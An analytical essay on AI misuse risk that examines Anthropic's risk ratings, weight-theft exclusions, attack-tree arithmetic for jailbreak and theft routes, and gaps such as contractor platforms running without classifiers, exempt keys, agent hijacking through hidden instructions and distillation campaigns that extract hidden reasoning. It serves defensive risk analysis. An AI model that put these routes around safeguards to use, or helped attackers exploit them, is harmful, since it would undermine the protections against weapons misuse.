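The policy sets out what a developer should be able to argue, while Anthropic's Risk Reports give its view of the actual risk. In February, it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, its rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

These ratings depend on weight security to different degrees. The report lists controls against weight theft among the protections for known weapons, alongside classifiers, monitoring and bug bounties. The threat is individuals or small groups with limited resources, so the rating covers roughly the same attackers as the security target. But the assessment is mostly about jailbreaks, especially highly effective ones that become public. Weight security takes up less than a page of the chapter, plus a short appendix that describes the controls and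 the excluded attackers.

The only current protection against novel weapons in the report's summary is continued monitoring of the models' capabilities. The rating depends on Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons. If that is right, it also applies to a stolen copy, so the gaps in the security target hardly matter for this threat.

A judgement about capability can therefore cover attackers whom security does not, but it has to allow for what they might do to the model. A state could train a stolen copy further on its own research data, and tests of the original would then underestimate the copy's capability. If a later model turned out to be capable enough, nothing else listed for this risk in February would keep the rating low.

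In August, Anthropic rated none of its main risks above "low", according to the blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic also revised its February rating for known weapons to a worse one after discovering that some of its classifiers had been off for eleven months on a platform used by contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this lapse as the most serious thing in the report. The February rating was too favourable because Anthropic was wrong about one route to its models, and an undetected theft could make a rating wrong in the same way.

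The August report has much the same exclusions on stolen weights as the February one, and it acknowledges that no frontier developer can keep the excluded attackers out. A low rating can be consistent with this if, for example, those attackers are unlikely to try, or if they would gain little and keep the copy to themselves. But the rating then depends on what these attackers want and already know, which is much harder to test than a classifier.

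Anthropic's ratings are also its own judgements, and outside reviewers have disagreed with at least one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. That is a reason to want the same kind of review for the weapons ratings, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Google DeepMind's framework has a similar mismatch. Its definition of misuse includes attackers with stolen models, but its test of deployment safeguards leaves them to a separate condition. Anthropic's combined wording is better in this respect because a developer must say something about theft to meet it.

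### Do states have little to gain?

The main argument for the exclusions is that states already have experts, so a stolen model would hardly help them. Anthropic made a version of this argument about chemical and biological weapons in 2025. The argument's strength depends on what a state still lacks, which differs between biology, hacking and AI research.

In biology, the argument was reasonable for the models of 2025. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* notes that American intelligence agencies believe several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme does not need a chatbot that helps people with an undergraduate degree. RAND (2026) likewise recommends different defences for different attackers. Cutting off access to materials and information may stop a lone individual, whereas the threat of higher costs or of getting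 caught is more likely to discourage a state programme. If fear of the consequences is the main restraint on states, keeping the weights secret makes less difference.

But Anthropic no longer gives the same assurance about its current models. In its September report on misuse, quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), the company wrote that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, but that it "cannot make that same assurance" for today's models.

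Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have military uses. In one case, a request for supposedly civilian work on making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous came from a military research facility. These institutions routinely evade Anthropic's access controls, so they presumably find the models useful. This is only weak evidence that the models help with weapons, because a model can save a laboratory time on civilian work without helping with the hard parts of a weapons programme.

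The argument also assumes that states able to steal the weights already have weapons experts. But a state could have excellent hackers and hardly any specialists in biological weapons. A model at CB-2 would give such a state the knowledge it lacked. The argument is therefore much stronger for a state with a long-established weapons programme than for states in general.

Anthropic is strengthening its API safeguards against sophisticated users. Claude Fable 5 blocks a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and military uses. In February, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one hope as being to "stay ahead of even state-sponsored threat actors", and records that the company completed the goal in October. These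 efforts make sense only if sophisticated users, including some working for states, might gain something dangerous from the model. If so, Anthropic can't leave states out of its security target on the ground that they would gain little.

The argument seems stronger at first for hacking, because any state that could steal the weights from a well-protected laboratory must already have expert hackers.

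Yet state-backed hackers have increasingly used Anthropic's models, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). A model can help them without teaching them anything new, by doing routine work. Suppose a state has 100 skilled hackers and each operation occupies ten of them for a year. The state can run ten operations a year, or 20 if AI does half the work, even if none of them is more sophisticated. In the uplift model of the 2025 safety case, this would raise *a*, the number of attempts, and leave *p(t)*, the chance that each one succeeds, unchanged. A test of whether the model helps an expert with a difficult task would not detect this increase.

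States can already get some of this help through ordinary accounts, but Anthropic can close those accounts when it finds them. A stolen copy of the model would also give the hackers the help that the classifiers now block.

Anthropic makes no combined claim about hacking to compare with its security target, and the policy has no threshold for hacking. The commentator thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. The commentator accepts that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own to qualify, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

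In AI research, a thief with more expertise would probably gain more from a stolen model. A novice can't do much with one to build a better model, but a laboratory with hundreds of researchers and many thousands of chips can use it for this immediately. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's estimates of how much Anthropic benefits. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of its models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

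Anthropic acts as though its rivals could gain a lot from learning about its research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a description of the research could speed up a competitor, the model that does part of the research probably could too.

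Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also written that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A state that stole the weights would come closer to being first. If its best model was a year behind Anthropic's, it would close that gap the day it started running the copy, even if the copy never sped up its research.

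How much further the state could then go is uncertain. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, with Anthropic's researchers, tools and computing power, and a state with far fewer chips might gain much less from the same model. It would also need to keep stealing newer models, or improve its copy quickly, to avoid falling behind again. The danger also depends on what the state builds and how it uses it, since faster AI research isn't a catastrophe in itself. But these limits don't make the gain small for a state that already has a strong AI industry, which is also among the attackers most likely to get past ASL-3.

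## How do attack trees combine the two claims?

Evidence about jailbreaks and evidence about theft come from different tests, often with results in different units. To work out which attackers the two kinds of protection stop together, a developer needs a rule for combining the evidence. Security engineers have a standard method for this, the attack tree, which Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced to a wide audience of programmers.

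### How values pass up a tree

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, called the root and usually drawn at the top. The next level shows the ways of reaching the goal, and the level below that shows the steps each way requires. Branches join at either an OR node, where the attacker needs only one of them, or an AND node, where the attacker needs all of them.

Schneier's example is a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation and come back later. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it. This is an AND node because the burglar has to both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say the combination.

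The analyst gives a value to each leaf (a step the tree doesn't break down further) and then works upward. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' costs. The root's value is then the cost of the cheapest complete attack.

In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needed no special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to someone who knew the combination. He then supposed that the owner paid this person more, raising the necessary bribe to $80,000. The cost of the cheapest attack rose only to $60,000, because the burglar would hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

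Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out in 2005 when this upward calculation is valid. They treat a tree simply as a list of complete attacks, each made up of leaf steps. Two analysts may group the same attacks differently and draw different trees, but both should get the same value at the root. This works if the order of combining values doesn't matter and if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Costs meet the second condition because

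x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

The value at each node of an attack tree can also be the minimum skill an attacker needs. An AND node then takes the maximum of its branches, since the attacker has to be skilled enough for the hardest step, and an OR node takes the minimum.

### A tree with a jailbreak branch and a theft branch

Suppose the attacker's goal is to obtain the model's unsafeguarded help. The costs below are invented.

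- Obtain the model's unsafeguarded help (OR): $200,000
  - Jailbreak the developer's service (AND): $200,000
    - Find a universal jailbreak: $150,000
    - Replace banned accounts until the project is finished: $50,000
  - Steal the model and run it (AND): $5 million
    - Reach the weights: $4 million
    - Copy them out unnoticed: $900,000
    - Run the copy and remove its refusals: $100,000

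*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) does a similar sum for the jailbreak branch, in units of time. One red team looks for jailbreaks, another looks for ways around the identity checks, and the paper adds the two delays together.

In the invented tree, the developer can claim to stop attackers with less than $200,000 to spend. Suppose it then improves its classifiers so much that a jailbreak costs $50 million.

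| Change | Jailbreak | Theft | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Better safeguards | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Better weight security | $200,000 | $50 million | $200,000 |
| Both | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

A jailbreak now costs 250 times as much, but the bound is only 25 times as high, because an attacker can steal the weights for $5 million. If the developer announced that dangerous help from its model cost $50 million, the figure would be correct for its service but ten times too high for the model as a whole. Any money it spent on raising the cost of a jailbreak above $5 million did not raise the bound.

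By the same rule, improving safeguards can matter more than improving security. While a jailbreak costs $200,000, making theft ten times as expensive does not hinder an attacker who wants the cheapest way in. This supports part of Anthropic's reasoning in 2025, when it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause widespread misuse.

A developer can't use the same upward calculation to find its cheapest defence. Mauw and Oostdijk give defence costs as an example of a value that breaks the rules. Suppose a thief can reach the weights by hacking or bribery, and then has to copy them out. Blocking each way in would cost the developer $3 million, and blocking the copying would cost $5 million. Working up the tree, the developer compares $6 million for blocking both ways in with $5 million for blocking the copying, and gets $5 million. But if it finds the cheapest defence against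 each complete attack and adds up the costs, it gets $6 million. The lower figure is correct here because one limit on outgoing data would stop both attacks. To find such savings, the developer has to look at how its controls overlap instead of only pricing the defence against each attack separately.

The cheapest attack also isn't always the most harmful. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, calculate the greatest damage an attacker can do with a given budget. Suppose a jailbreak lets an attacker do one unit of damage before the developer fixes it, and a stolen copy lets the attacker do 20. An attacker with $1 million can then do one unit of damage, while one with $5 million can do 20. The $200,000 bound is the budget at which damage becomes possible, but it doesn't show the jump at $5 million. A developer could show that jump by reporting the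 damage possible at each budget.

### When the bound is a list of attackers

Developers usually describe their security targets as kinds of attackers, not as amounts of money. In that case the developer should list, for each route, the adversary classes that its protections stop. An attacker needs only one open route, so the combined bound contains only the classes that appear on every list. In mathematical terms it is the intersection of the lists:

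covered classes = (stopped from jailbreaking) ∩ (stopped from stealing)

Suppose the developer is worried about novices, jailbreak specialists and a ransomware gang. The specialists understand language models but can't break into a company's network, while the gang can break in but doesn't understand language models.

| Class | Stopped from jailbreaking? | Stopped from stealing? | In the combined bound? |
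|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak specialists | No | Yes | No |
| Ransomware gang | Yes | No | No |

The safeguards and the security each stop two of the three classes of attacker, but the combined bound contains only novices, because they are the only class that both stop. If the developer compared only the number of classes each protection stops, it would wrongly conclude that it had covered two.

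The intersection becomes a minimum only if the classes are strictly ordered, so that each can do everything the weaker ones can. A protection that stops one class then also stops every class below it. If the safeguards stop classes 1 to 4 and the security stops classes 1 to 3, the combined bound is classes 1 to 3. *ATM* (2023), which presents a formal language for querying attack trees, makes the same requirement by defining measures such as minimum cost and minimum skill over values that fall in a single order.

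RAND's five classes meet this condition by definition. But they rank operations to steal the weights, not skill at jailbreaking. A developer therefore can't take the lower of an SL3 rating and a jailbreak result for "expert users" until it works out how the attackers in the SL3 rating relate to those users. An employee with access but little money also doesn't fit the ranking.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes attackers by several separate attributes, each divided into tiers. It was written for open-weight models, but the approach also suits this problem. One attacker is clearly more capable than another only if they rank at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. This avoids forcing a ranking on two attackers who are each stronger on a different attribute, but it takes more work. Four attributes with three tiers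 each give 81 possible profiles, which a developer would have to group before testing its protections against them.

Novices can also use a copy of the weights that somebody else stole. If the developer wants its bound to cover all use by novices, it can mark them as stopped on the theft route only if they are unlikely to obtain such a copy.

### Chances of success

A list of classes treats each attacker as either stopped or not, but a real protection only makes success less likely. The developer can instead put probabilities into the tree. At an AND node, the developer multiplies the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If a thief has a 40% chance of reaching the weights, then a 50% chance of copying them out, and then a 50% chance of getting the copy to run, the theft has a 10% chance of succeeding.

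At an OR node, the developer needs the chance that at least one route works. Suppose the same attacker has a 1% chance of finding a good enough jailbreak, tries both routes, and succeeds or fails at each independently. The chance of getting the model's help is

1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.109, or 10.9%

An attacker with time for only one attempt might instead choose the route more likely to succeed. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) handles this case by taking the largest probability among the complete attacks.

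| How the attacker behaves | Starting chance | Jailbreak chance halved | Theft chance halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both routes | 10.9% | 10.45% | 5.95% |
| Tries only the likelier route | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Halving the chance of a jailbreak lowers the total by less than half a percentage point if the attacker tries both routes, and doesn't lower it at all if the attacker tries only the likelier one. Even perfect safeguards would leave the 10% chance of theft. But if the attacker tries both routes, taking half a percentage point off the chance of theft gives a total of about 10.4%, almost the same as taking half a point off the chance of a jailbreak. Halving the chance of theft helps so much because that chance is large to begin with.

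The two rules give similar answers here because one route is far more likely to succeed than the other. They give different answers when there are many comparable routes. An attacker with ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 10% chance using one of them and a 65% chance using all ten. Choosing the most promising route also assumes that the attacker knows the odds. Someone who wrongly thought jailbreaking was easier would have only a 1% chance of success.

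### When one failure opens both routes

Independence is a strong assumption for two routes into the same company. An intruder who took over an administrator's account that controls both the weights and the classifiers could use either route, by copying the model or by switching off its safeguards.

Suppose the chance of this is 3%, and that neither the jailbreak testers nor the security team had included it in their estimates. The attacker now has a 3% chance of certain success, and otherwise the same 10.9% chance as before:

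0.03 + 0.97 × 0.109 = 0.136, or 13.6%

A developer could easily err in the other direction by adding the break-in separately to each branch. The chances would then be about 4% for the jailbreak and 12.7% for theft. Combining those as if they were independent gives 16.2%, because the calculation counts the same break-in twice. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives different algorithms for trees whose branches are fully separate and for diagrams in which branches share a part. A developer whose administrators control both protections needs an algorithm for shared parts.

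Costs can be double counted in the same way. Mauw and Oostdijk allow a step to appear more than once in an attack, and their rule adds the step's cost each time. The total is right if a thief has to bribe two guards, but too high if one stolen password opens two doors.

But however two routes are linked, the chance that at least one of them works is always between the larger of their two chances and the sum of both. With chances of 1% and 10%, it is between 10% and 11%, so the link can change the result by at most one percentage point. In the administrator example, the larger problem was that both teams had left out the break-in.

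Whether protections on the *same* route tend to fail together matters much more. Suppose a thief has to get past two controls, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the thief has a 1% chance of getting past both, but if they always fail together, the chance is 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated protect no better than one. It also says that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. The paper discusses techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to locks and classifiers.

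AI could itself become a shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI models build, defend and test, and warns that the models' mistakes will tend to coincide because they come from the same kind of system. If a developer used one model both to write and to review the software guarding its weights, the review might miss the same flaws that the model introduced. Multiplying the two failure rates would be more reasonable if the reviewers were human or the review tools were built differently.

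### Missing branches, unreliable costs and attackers who adapt

An analyst can calculate only with the attacks in the tree, and Schneier admits there is always a chance that one has been forgotten. RAND likewise calls its list of 38 ways to get closer to the weights "not exhaustive" and assumes there are others that security experts don't yet know about.

Leaving a route out of the tree can make the model look safer than it is, because another branch at an OR node can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it. If the cheapest attack in a correctly priced tree costs $5 million, the developer has shown that an attack costs *at most* $5 million, while a safety case has to show that it costs *at least* that much. Leaving out a step at an AND node instead makes the attack look easier than it is. For example, a tree that omits the work of reconstructing a model's serving code would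 understate the cost of theft.

Newer methods make it easier to build large trees, but they don't remove this problem. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses AI agents to write a separate tree for each threat to a system. *MATRA* (2026) has a person build trees for systems that let AI act on its own, using published catalogues of attacks and the particular system's design. Both should help an analyst who would otherwise overlook a well-known technique. They are less likely to find an unpublished attack, the kind a capable state would probably use. They also wouldn't help with a route the developer doesn't know it has, such as the contractors' platform on which Anthropic's classifiers were off for eleven months.

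*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines whether techniques for controlling very capable AI also make it easier to misuse. It deliberately excludes outsiders who obtain the weights illegally, though a footnote describes cyberattacks on the weights as a very important factor in misuse. This exclusion is reasonable in a philosophical argument, but a developer that left theft out of an attack tree could not call the result a bound on misuse.

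The costs are also hard to estimate, partly because they differ between attackers. RAND warns that a state that already owns the necessary tools and infrastructure may pay far less for one more operation than it would cost to start from nothing. A theft that costs a criminal group $5 million might cost a state a small fraction of that. The developer should estimate costs separately for each adversary class, or at least use the lowest cost that any class in its bound would face.

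Jailbreaks have an even less stable price. The first person to find one may spend $150,000, but once it is posted online, everyone else can get it for free. Clymer and colleagues address this by having their hypothetical developer monitor the black market and buy any jailbreak whose price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. This could keep the leaf's value roughly accurate. Buying stolen weights would not have the same effect, because the seller can keep a copy and sell it again.

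Using the best estimate for every cost makes the bound too high on average. Suppose each of two routes is equally likely to cost $1 million or $9 million, independently of the other. Each costs $5 million on average, so a developer that put the averages into its tree would report a bound of $5 million. But there is a three in four chance that at least one route costs only $1 million, and the cheaper of the two costs $3 million on average. The error grows with the number of uncertain routes. A developer can avoid it by repeatedly drawing a possible cost for each route, finding the cheapest attack each time, and reporting how often that attack costs less than a given budget.

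The hardest problem is that attackers respond to defences. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack trees and related methods, describes models in which a rational attacker considers the gain from success, the cost of trying, the chance of success, and the chance and price of being caught. Here is an invented attacker for whom the model is worth $72 million:

| Option | Gain × chance | Cost | Expected penalty | Net value |
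|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, 1% chance | $720,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $420,000 |
| Theft, 10% chance | $7.2 million | $5 million | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Jailbreak after better safeguards, 0.5% chance | $360,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

At first this attacker prefers the jailbreak, even though theft is ten times as likely to work. When the developer halves the jailbreak's chance of success, theft becomes the better option, and the attacker's chance of getting the model's help rises from 1% to 10%. This is an extreme form of the effect that Anthropic reportedly expects when it closes other ways of getting its models' help. If the model were worth only $60 million to the attacker, theft would lose money and the jailbreak would only break even, so the same improvement might lead the attacker to give up.

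Such calculations depend on knowing what attackers want, and many attackers, including most states, don't measure what they want in money. According to the survey, researchers also found that the mathematics of the first model of this kind was imprecise and inconsistent with Mauw and Oostdijk's foundations, and others later improved the model.

*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models an attacker who can stop partway and accept some other payoff. It calculates how much one part of an attack is worth to the attacker for every possible value of that alternative. In the tree above, the alternative to continuing with a jailbreak might be attempting theft. The developer could then see how attractive theft would have to be before an attacker switched to it, which a tree with fixed probabilities can't show.

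### Risk models for AI misuse

Attack trees closely resemble fault trees, which engineers use to trace how failures of parts and people could combine to cause an accident. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, and ask how much of the approach would work for AI. They think the classical methods fit poorly because engineers have to identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, and a general-purpose AI system can fail in too many ways for that. This objection is probably weaker for theft than for jailbreaks. A jailbreak can be any text that works, while the weights are a file on machines that the developer or its hosts control, and security specialists have long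 experience of how thieves reach such files.

Jackson and colleagues see advantages in Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the chance of each event depends on others. In one, the administrator's account could be a single event that affects both the jailbreak and the theft, and the developer could revise its estimates after a new red-team result or a break-in. But someone has to supply all the conditional probabilities, and experts often struggle to give reliable ones. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes a less exact approach, which Jackson and colleagues describe as sorting risks into bands and recording the assumptions behind each one. Bands may suit the theft branch better than a figure such as 10%, because there is so little data. By 2024, RAND could point to only one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

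*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed estimates of the risk from AI misuse. It models nine cyberattack scenarios, some labelled with RAND's classes, such as ransomware attacks at OC3. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through all its steps, and the damage if it does. They then estimated how AI changes each of these. Nine security experts provided the estimates for one scenario, and language models imitating experts provided them at larger scale. The results suggest that the AI available at the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

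None of their four factors covers how the attacker gets the AI's help, so their results don't show how much of the risk would come from jailbreaks and how much from stolen weights. A developer could include both routes by estimating how many attackers would get unsafeguarded help through each. But the experts' estimates of the number of attackers were among the most varied, while they agreed much more closely about the probabilities.

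## What other routes reach the model without its safeguards?

An attack tree with only a jailbreak branch and a theft branch is incomplete, because a developer could prevent every jailbreak and every theft and still leave other routes open. Some people reach the developer's model through connections where its safeguards don't run. Others copy the model's abilities into a model of their own, or already hold the weights with the developer's permission.

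### Contractors without classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on its platforms for this work. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so the traffic never reached review.

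According to a footnote in the report, an attacker could probably have used this route by getting a job at one of Anthropic's outside vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Anthropic left the vetting to these vendors, and many of their checks could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training.

A contractor with such access would have had less control over the model than someone who stole the weights, because Anthropic could end the access at any time and the contractor couldn't retrain the model. But the contractor wouldn't have needed chips to run it. Refusal training presumably still applied, though Anthropic wrote in February that widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most models that lack such classifiers.

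Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers, whose job gave them an excuse to ask for dangerous information. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and five of those 378 were malicious, the sample had about a two in three chance of missing all five. Staff might also have mistaken a malicious transcript for honest work.

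Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It expects a novice's weapons project to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. But someone could spread a project over many short conversations, and the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. In February the company acknowledged that it didn't know whether a non-expert could get a useful plan from a single session. thezvi objects that an attacker may be stuck on one problem that they could solve in a single conversation.

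Neither of the two usual claims clearly covers this route. Anthropic's combined claim refers to "product surfaces" and theft, but the contractors were neither customers nor thieves. Bug-bounty hunters attack the model with its classifiers on, so their testing could not have revealed the gap. The closest claim in the 2025 safety case is C3, that the safeguards will stay in place. A developer would have to add that every connection to the model either runs the safeguards or is on a list of known exceptions, and then check this against real traffic.

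Such a list can be incomplete. Anthropic's February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and the company now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

Anthropic learned of another such route in April 2026 from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. thezvi thinks the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, and worries more that they used it to train another model.

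### Approved exemptions

Anthropic also leaves the classifiers off for some customers, because legitimate biology work sometimes needs answers that the classifiers block. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. A version for the US government had no fixed limit on users.

Anthropic vets applicants by hand. Since November 2025, it has given exemptions in large organisations only to individual employees who need them, though it still assesses the whole organisation's security.

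The number of users exempt from the safeguards matters even if nearly all of them are honest and careful. Suppose each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the access or losing it to someone who misuses it. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 0.3% with 300 users and about 10% with 10,000.

Key theft is a realistic danger. In the ShinyHunters cases that Anthropic described in September, criminals stole AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Nothing suggests that this key had an exemption from the safeguards, but an exempt key could be stolen in the same way. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked keys, particularly those of organisations with exemptions.

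An attacker might also hijack an exempt customer's AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would give meaningful help with a biological weapon. One argument in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already make money by using them for free computing, yet no large operation of this kind seems to exist. This is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against hijacking by a single attacker who needs only a few dozen answers and doesn't care about profit.

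Outside testers can get even more access than exempt customers. For example, during part of a three-day test, Deloitte's biosecurity staff used a version of Claude that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They are a small group, but a complete list of exceptions would include them.

To cover all these people, a developer needs a claim about vetting and account security, because jailbreak tests are irrelevant to someone whose account has no classifiers to get past.

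This claim will probably matter more in future. After examining several research projects that could lead to either medicines or weapons, Anthropic concluded in September that classifiers can't reliably tell good intentions from bad in such work. It now thinks the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Those programmes depend on knowing who the user is, which resellers can hide. In one case, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour using it to draft an entire grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. Ordinary classifiers still run on relayed requests, so a relay normally gives users less access than an exemption does. If a reseller got hold of a trusted account, its customers could get unblocked answers while staying anonymous.

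### Copying abilities through the answers

Companies often make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the original's answers. A rival can do the same without permission by collecting answers through the ordinary service.

The rival never touches the original weights, so controls on access to them don't help. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because the transcripts are small. According to the blogger's account of the August report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the student model on tests of coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript had 20,000 characters, 10,000 of them would take up about 200 megabytes, while the weights of Kimi K3 are nearly 8,000 times larger.

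In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its models without permission and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the first two campaigns lasted the full three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
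| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, while MiniMax got them through a reseller it set up behind a shell company.

These are allegations by a competitor, and the counts measure traffic, not useful training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers the replies. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the count for each company is uncertain. But even the smallest count is 40 times Anthropic's threshold of 10,000, so moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion that the companies could collect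 enough.

It is less clear how much dangerous ability the students gained. Anthropic says its experiments show that a student can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the transcripts contain little about either subject, because it picks up general reasoning. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic's result is plausible, but it reports no scores, so we can't tell how close a student comes to the original. Some of a student's ability also comes from the work of the company that trained it.

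Anthropic's main defence is to show summaries in place of detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training. To test this, it trained student models on transcripts from its own products. The blogger reports that the defence clearly reduced what the students learned about coding and hacking, but that the results for biology were mixed. The defence is therefore least certain to work for the weapons that ASL-3 was designed to address. Anthropic calls its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

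API safeguards can still block part of this route. Zhipu tried to copy hacking abilities from Claude Fable 5 but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the attempt. It then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Account bans had less effect on Alibaba, which quickly switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first.

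Unlike stealing the weights, distillation gives an attacker only part of the original model's ability. It also takes chips, skilled staff and a model to train, which puts it beyond novices and most criminals. But the company that builds the student model controls it completely, and if it publishes the student's weights, novices can use them too.

Ordinary jailbreak tests don't cover this route because most of the requests are harmless individually. A developer would need to claim separately that a student model trained on as many answers as an attacker could realistically collect would add no more than a stated amount of uplift. It could support this claim by training and testing such students, as Anthropic has begun to do.

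### Copies in partners' hands

Claude Gov, the version for the American government, runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret networks. In February, Anthropic said it would serve as many authorised users there as capacity allowed, without requiring classifiers, and noted that millions of people have the necessary security clearances.

These users go through substantial vetting and can reach the model only from approved secure locations. That should make it hard for one of them to use the model for months on a private weapons project, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a foreign agent who had a clearance and needed only a few answers.

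The networks are isolated, so they presumably contain a copy of the weights. Anthropic's description doesn't specify whether Anthropic, Amazon or the government controls that copy. Whoever controls it wouldn't need to break in to turn off any remaining safeguards, or to keep running the model after their agreement with Anthropic ended. Doing so might breach a contract, but a claim that nobody will steal the weights doesn't clearly cover an organisation that received them lawfully.

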